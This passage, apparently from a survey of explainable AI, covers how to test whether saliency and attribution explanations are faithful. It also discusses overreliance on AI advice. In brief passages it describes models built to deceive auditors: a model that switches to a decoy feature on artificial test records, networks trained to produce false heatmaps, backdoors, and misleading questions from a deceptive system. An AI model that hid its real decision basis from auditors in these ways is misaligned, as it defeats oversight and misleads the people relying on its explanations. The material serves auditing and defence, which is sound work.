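Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which limit access to the AI's recommendation so that people have to reason for themselves. According to Danry and colleagues, these measures significantly reduced overreliance in a task about healthy food, but people found them more demanding. Outside the laboratory, busy users may switch off a feature that slows them down.

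Another limit of asking people for their own answer first is that it protects them only as far as their confidence is justified. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. People who are confident but wrong will therefore resist good advice too.

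Another approach is for the AI to ask users questions instead of giving them explanations. Danry and colleagues describe earlier work in which an AI turned the information behind its verdict into questions. People spotted logically flawed statements better with these questions than with no feedback, or even with explanations from a system that was always right. Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could use misleading questions in the same way.

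The software can also decide when a person's judgement is needed. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% if the system had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was well above the next, and used the person's answer otherwise. The people who saw the probabilities were 60.5% accurate. The calculation was done afterwards using the same people's answers, so the method still needs a separate test.

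Cabitza and colleagues similarly recommend withholding explanations when the model's confidence is low. Neither rule would catch errors that the model makes with high confidence, as it often did on the LSAT questions.

Matschak and colleagues suggest reminding users that the final decision is theirs and asking them to justify any change to their first answer, but their experiment tested neither measure. Masters and colleagues' table of routes has more support. Users who saw it switched to bad recommendations far less often, and it takes almost no effort to use. However, it works only where a few facts, such as travel times, settle the question.

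Walsh recommends checking a language model's answers outside the chat and using separate AI systems to review them. A second model may make the same mistakes as the first, so when an answer depends on a fact, looking it up in an independent source is safer.

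## How to test whether an explanation is accurate

A reader can often check a model's answer against an independent source, but no such source records why the model gave it. For example, a biopsy can show whether a classifier was right to call a mole cancerous, but not which pixels led to that output. If a heatmap explaining the output closely matches a doctor's outline of the mole, that is evidence only that the heatmap is plausible. As Sarpong and Commey point out, the model may have relied on something outside the outline.

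Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, by working out what else would have to be true if the explanation were accurate.

### Scrambling the model

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. They also shuffled the training labels and trained a new network to memorise them, so that it learned no real connection between images and labels.

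Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the model's weights were randomized, as they should. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using any trained model. Such a heatmap can be convincing because people expect the evidence for "bird" to be where the bird is.

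Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores from integrated gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the input, but the bird was still visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so in a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also traced the similarity between maps before and after randomisation to this multiplication. They found that conclusions from images did not directly apply to text.

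Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a method can fail this test for other reasons. A picture of a digit contains nothing else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit. When they used pictures with several objects, guided backpropagation's heatmaps did differ between the two networks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, add that scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no top layer can respond to it, so an accurate heatmap should leave the grass blank both before and after the scrambling. They also show that a method could ignore the model and still get an excellent score by producing random noise, because two heatmaps of random noise don't resemble each other.

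The result also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose three patches score 10, 11 and 12 before scrambling and 12, 11 and 10 afterwards. The ranking has reversed, but the cosine similarity, which compares the overall direction of two lists of numbers, is 0.99. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that one method's heatmaps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 but a rank correlation of −0.163.

Controls make the test more informative. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, randomises the model's weights with five different seeds and compares each explanation with the raw input. An explanation that closely resembles the input may show little beyond the input itself.

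Even with good controls, this test evaluates the explanation method, not its accuracy on a particular model. Heo and colleagues trained networks to make Grad-CAM highlight the edge of every picture. Scrambling those networks' weights would probably remove the highlighting, so Grad-CAM would pass the test even though its original heatmaps were false.

### Removing the top features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output falls. A variant keeps only those features. For a fair comparison, both tests should also be run on random sets of the same number of features.

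The usual weakness of tests that remove parts of an input is that they create inputs unlike the data the model was trained on. A photograph with a grey hole in it may confuse a network whatever the hole covers. *ICE* (2026) gives the example of an explanation that selects the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" from the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie". When the test deleted all the other words, the selected words beat randomly chosen ones 92% of the time, and the explanation was rated "faithful". When the test replaced the other words instead, the selected words won only 68% of the time, and the rating was "weakly faithful".

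ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests an explanation by removing the features it ranks as most important and training a new model on the remaining data. According to Sarpong and Commey, it is one of the more defensible tests, but it requires a lot of computation and, like other retraining methods, describes the new model rather than the original.

Redundant features cause a different error. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two sensors detects smoke, and both do. Removing either sensor alone leaves the alarm on, so each looks unimportant, but removing both turns it off. Testers therefore need to remove related features together as well as separately.

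A deletion test can also support a false explanation. The model described earlier decides by race for real people and by a decoy feature for artificial records. For a real person with a value of 1 for both features, it outputs 1. Replacing the decoy with 0 creates an artificial record, so the model uses the decoy and outputs 0. Replacing race with 0 also creates an artificial record, but the decoy is still 1, so the output stays at 1. The test would wrongly indicate that the decoy affects the decision about this person and race does not.

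Deletion and randomisation tests can give conflicting results for the same method. In a deletion test that replaced parts of images with blurred copies, Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient, the reverse of Adebayo's randomisation result. They treat this as evidence against ranking methods by randomisation. But covering the main object in a photograph will lower most classifiers' confidence, so a heatmap that only traces the object might also do well. Running an edge detector through the same deletion test would show how well a method can score without using the model.

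### Planting the answer

When the ground truth is missing, researchers can build a test case in which they know the reason for the model's answer. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group of classes. The heatmap for "espresso" should therefore not highlight the baboon. In the examples they show, gradient and guided backpropagation heatmaps from the trained network highlighted the espresso, while heatmaps from an untrained network highlighted both pictures. However, the trained network was right only about 77% of the time, and when it was wrong, nobody could be sure which picture it had used.

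In one experiment, researchers added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of digits. They trained one network to identify the addition and another to read the digit. Each was 99% accurate, and the heatmaps highlighted the relevant object. But when nothing had been added, the first network's heatmap had no relevant object to highlight, so the correct heatmap can be undefined even when researchers choose what the network must detect.

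For text, Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Bastings and colleagues that plants a shortcut word in the training data, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks whether the explanation ranks that word near the top. The confirmation is essential because a model may solve the task in a way its designers did not intend. Slack and colleagues' loan model is another example of this planting approach, and the cue test applies the same idea to language models.

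Planted cases are the best way to show that a method can miss a certain kind of reason. A method's success on them is harder to generalise, because a method that finds an obvious watermark may still miss a subtle combination of features. Knowing the model's formula also doesn't always settle what the scores should be. In the microphone example, the formula shows how the model uses the second microphone, but researchers still disagree about whether that microphone should get a score of zero.

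### Changing the input and recording the output

For many practical questions, a direct query is simpler than an explanation. To find out whether a feature affects the output, change it many times and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries this takes. Let δ be the range over which the feature changes, ε the smallest change in output that matters, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change. With n values chosen at random from the range, their formula is

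chance of detecting an effect = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

Suppose the feature can rise by up to 0.05, a change of 0.01 in the output matters, and L is 1. Then 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.4, and five queries detect an effect with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The test gives no false alarms, because the output never changes if the feature has no effect.

The formula slightly overestimates the chance of detecting an effect. It assumes that the output can start changing on both sides of its peak, but if the peak is at the end of the range, it can do so on only one. The 0.4 then becomes 0.2, so five random queries succeed only 67% of the time, and it takes 11 to pass 90%. Evenly spaced queries at 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 detect every such effect, because the output cannot reach 0.01 and return to its starting value between two of them.

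In practice, L is usually unknown. If the output can change ten times as fast, the same guarantee takes 50 evenly spaced queries.

Testing several features at once takes many more queries. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues give roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%, although their formula gives about 22,000. If the effect peaks where all ten features reach the end of their ranges, random querying would take about 22 million queries. Testing the ten features one at a time takes only 50, but it would miss any effect that appears only when several change together. If the features are the pixels of a watermark, it makes more sense to change the whole watermark at once.

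Direct queries can also create off-data points, so the altered records should be ones that could plausibly occur.

### When explanation methods agree or disagree

Different explanation methods often rank the features of the same input differently, which Krishna and colleagues called the disagreement problem. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna's team compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

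Some of this disagreement is harmless. In the small model worked through earlier, the same feature had a gradient of 3 and a Shapley value of 2.5, and both were correct. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat missing features, and then measuring sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

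Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because the methods can share a flaw. If two methods are each wrong on 20% of inputs for unrelated reasons, they are both wrong on only 4%. If their errors have the same cause, they can both be wrong on the full 20%. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients are both subject to Bilodeau's theorem, and LIME and SHAP both rely on artificial inputs. Querying the model directly is a better check than using another attribution method.

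### Robustness requirements that conflict

Many evaluations test whether an explanation is robust, but researchers use that word for several different properties. Noppel and Wressnegger arrange them in a hierarchy, in which each definition has a restriction on which pairs of inputs to compare and a constraint on how their explanations may differ. Write d for the distance between two inputs, D for the distance between two explanations after rescaling, and g(x) for the explanation at x. Two of the definitions are:

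- Local similarity: if d(x, x′) ≤ δ, then D(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ ε.
- Lipschitz continuity: D(g(x), g(x′)) ≤ K × d(x, x′).

Lipschitz continuity is stricter than local similarity. With a Lipschitz constant of K = 2, inputs at most 0.05 apart have explanations at most 0.1 apart, so local similarity holds for δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1. But an explanation that jumps by 0.1 between arbitrarily close inputs can satisfy local similarity while breaking the Lipschitz condition for every K.

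A weaker version of either definition compares only inputs with the same label, because "why is this a dog?" and "why is this a cat?" are different questions. A much stricter rule might require identical explanations for any two nearby inputs. But a series of small changes can turn any image into any other, so every image would then need the same explanation.

The best definition depends on the expected attack. Local similarity protects against an attacker who keeps the label and changes the explanation, but it helps one who puts a sticker on a stop sign to change its label and wants the heatmap to stay normal. A defender could add a rule that the explanation must change by more than ε whenever the label changes. But two very close inputs on either side of a decision boundary would then need explanations that differ both by at most ε and by more than ε. The rule would also help an attacker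 who wants to change both the label and the explanation.

Ideally, an explanation would change when the model's reasons change, and only then. None of these definitions can require that, because they refer only to inputs, labels and explanations. In the earlier example of max(a, b), a tiny change to the input leaves the output the same but changes which feature the output responds to. The new gradient would fail a stability test even though it is accurate. Querying the model directly at both inputs would show that the output does respond to a different feature after the change.

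### Trust scores and reporting checklists

A proposal from 2026 combines stability and deletion into a single number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, define a trust score as the average of two parts. Robustness is high when random noise in the input barely changes the explanation. The other part, fidelity, is

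1 − |f(x) − f(x without its top features)| / |f(x)|.

The score was tested on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. The dataset had only 253 records, and one of its four classes had just three of them.

The fidelity formula is backwards because it gives higher scores when removing the top features changes the output less. If removing them lowers an output from 0.9 to 0.1, the explanation has found important features, but its fidelity is 0.11. If the output falls only to 0.85, fidelity is 0.94. The paper nevertheless describes high values as a sign that the top features matter. It presents LIME's 0.984 for the top three features of a neural network as a success, although removing them changed the output by only about 1.6% on average.

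Correcting this changes the ranking. LIME on the neural network had a slightly higher trust score than SHAP on XGBoost (a kind of boosted-tree model), 0.812 against 0.799. Subtracting fidelity from 1 before averaging gives about 0.43 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. XGBoost's fidelity also stayed at about 0.62 whether the researchers removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence in the model and warn that the score then loses its meaning.

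Even a corrected robustness score would leave out too much information. SHAP assigned zero to every feature for some records, so Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to make the calculation possible. With that constant, an explanation that is all zeros both before and after noise is added gets a perfect robustness score. Reporting the two parts of the score separately would make such cases easier to spot.

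Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is more useful, because it asks researchers to report what they did:

- the model, the output explained, the definition of a feature and the reference data
- how the method treats missing features, how it samples, which mathematical properties it has, and its sampling error
- the results of a randomisation test, a faithfulness measure and a stability measure, along with known failures that could apply.

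With this information, another researcher could repeat the calculation and see, for instance, that a score came from a black baseline. Providing the information takes little effort, and Sarpong and Commey fill in the whole list for an example credit model in one paragraph.

But the checklist relies on honest reporting. A company could complete every item accurately with reference rows it had selected to mislead. The checklist also requires only one measure of each kind, so authors can choose the most flattering. Sarpong and Commey report that Tomsett and colleagues found the method ranked highest by one measure was often ranked lowest by another. Simple pass marks can also hide detail. Sarpong and Commey's table lists integrated gradients as passing both randomisation tests, although Adebayo and colleagues found a split result.

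### Choosing a test

The table matches each source of error to the test most likely to expose it.

| Source of error | Test most likely to expose it | What the test can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A method that ignores the trained model | Randomise the weights or the labels | A method that produces noise |
| Correlated features and off-data points | Recompute with substitute values that fit the record | Errors in estimating those values |
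| An unsuitable baseline | Recompute with several baselines | Baselines that share the same problem |
| Too few samples | Repeat with new random seeds | Errors common to every run |
| A score misread as the effect of a change | Change the feature and record the output | Effects that need several features to change |
| A suppressor variable | Check whether the feature alone is associated with the target | Features that matter only in combination |
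| A ranking that depends on the training run | Retrain with several seeds | Rare reversals, if there are few models |
| An altered input | Recompute with smoothing | An attack aimed at the smoothed explanation |
| A model that detects test points | Explain recorded decisions, or look for anomalies | Decisions the company leaves out |
| A network trained to show false heatmaps | Delete regions in the heatmap's order and in random order | A backdoor whose trigger is absent |
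| Selected reference rows | Have the auditor draw the rows | Records removed before the draw |
| A fairwashed summary | Compare the model's decisions across groups | The reason for any gap |
| Written reasons that omit a cause | Plant a cue and see whether the model mentions it | Influences nobody thought to plant |
| Overreliance by readers | Count how often people correct wrong outputs | Behaviour outside the experiment |
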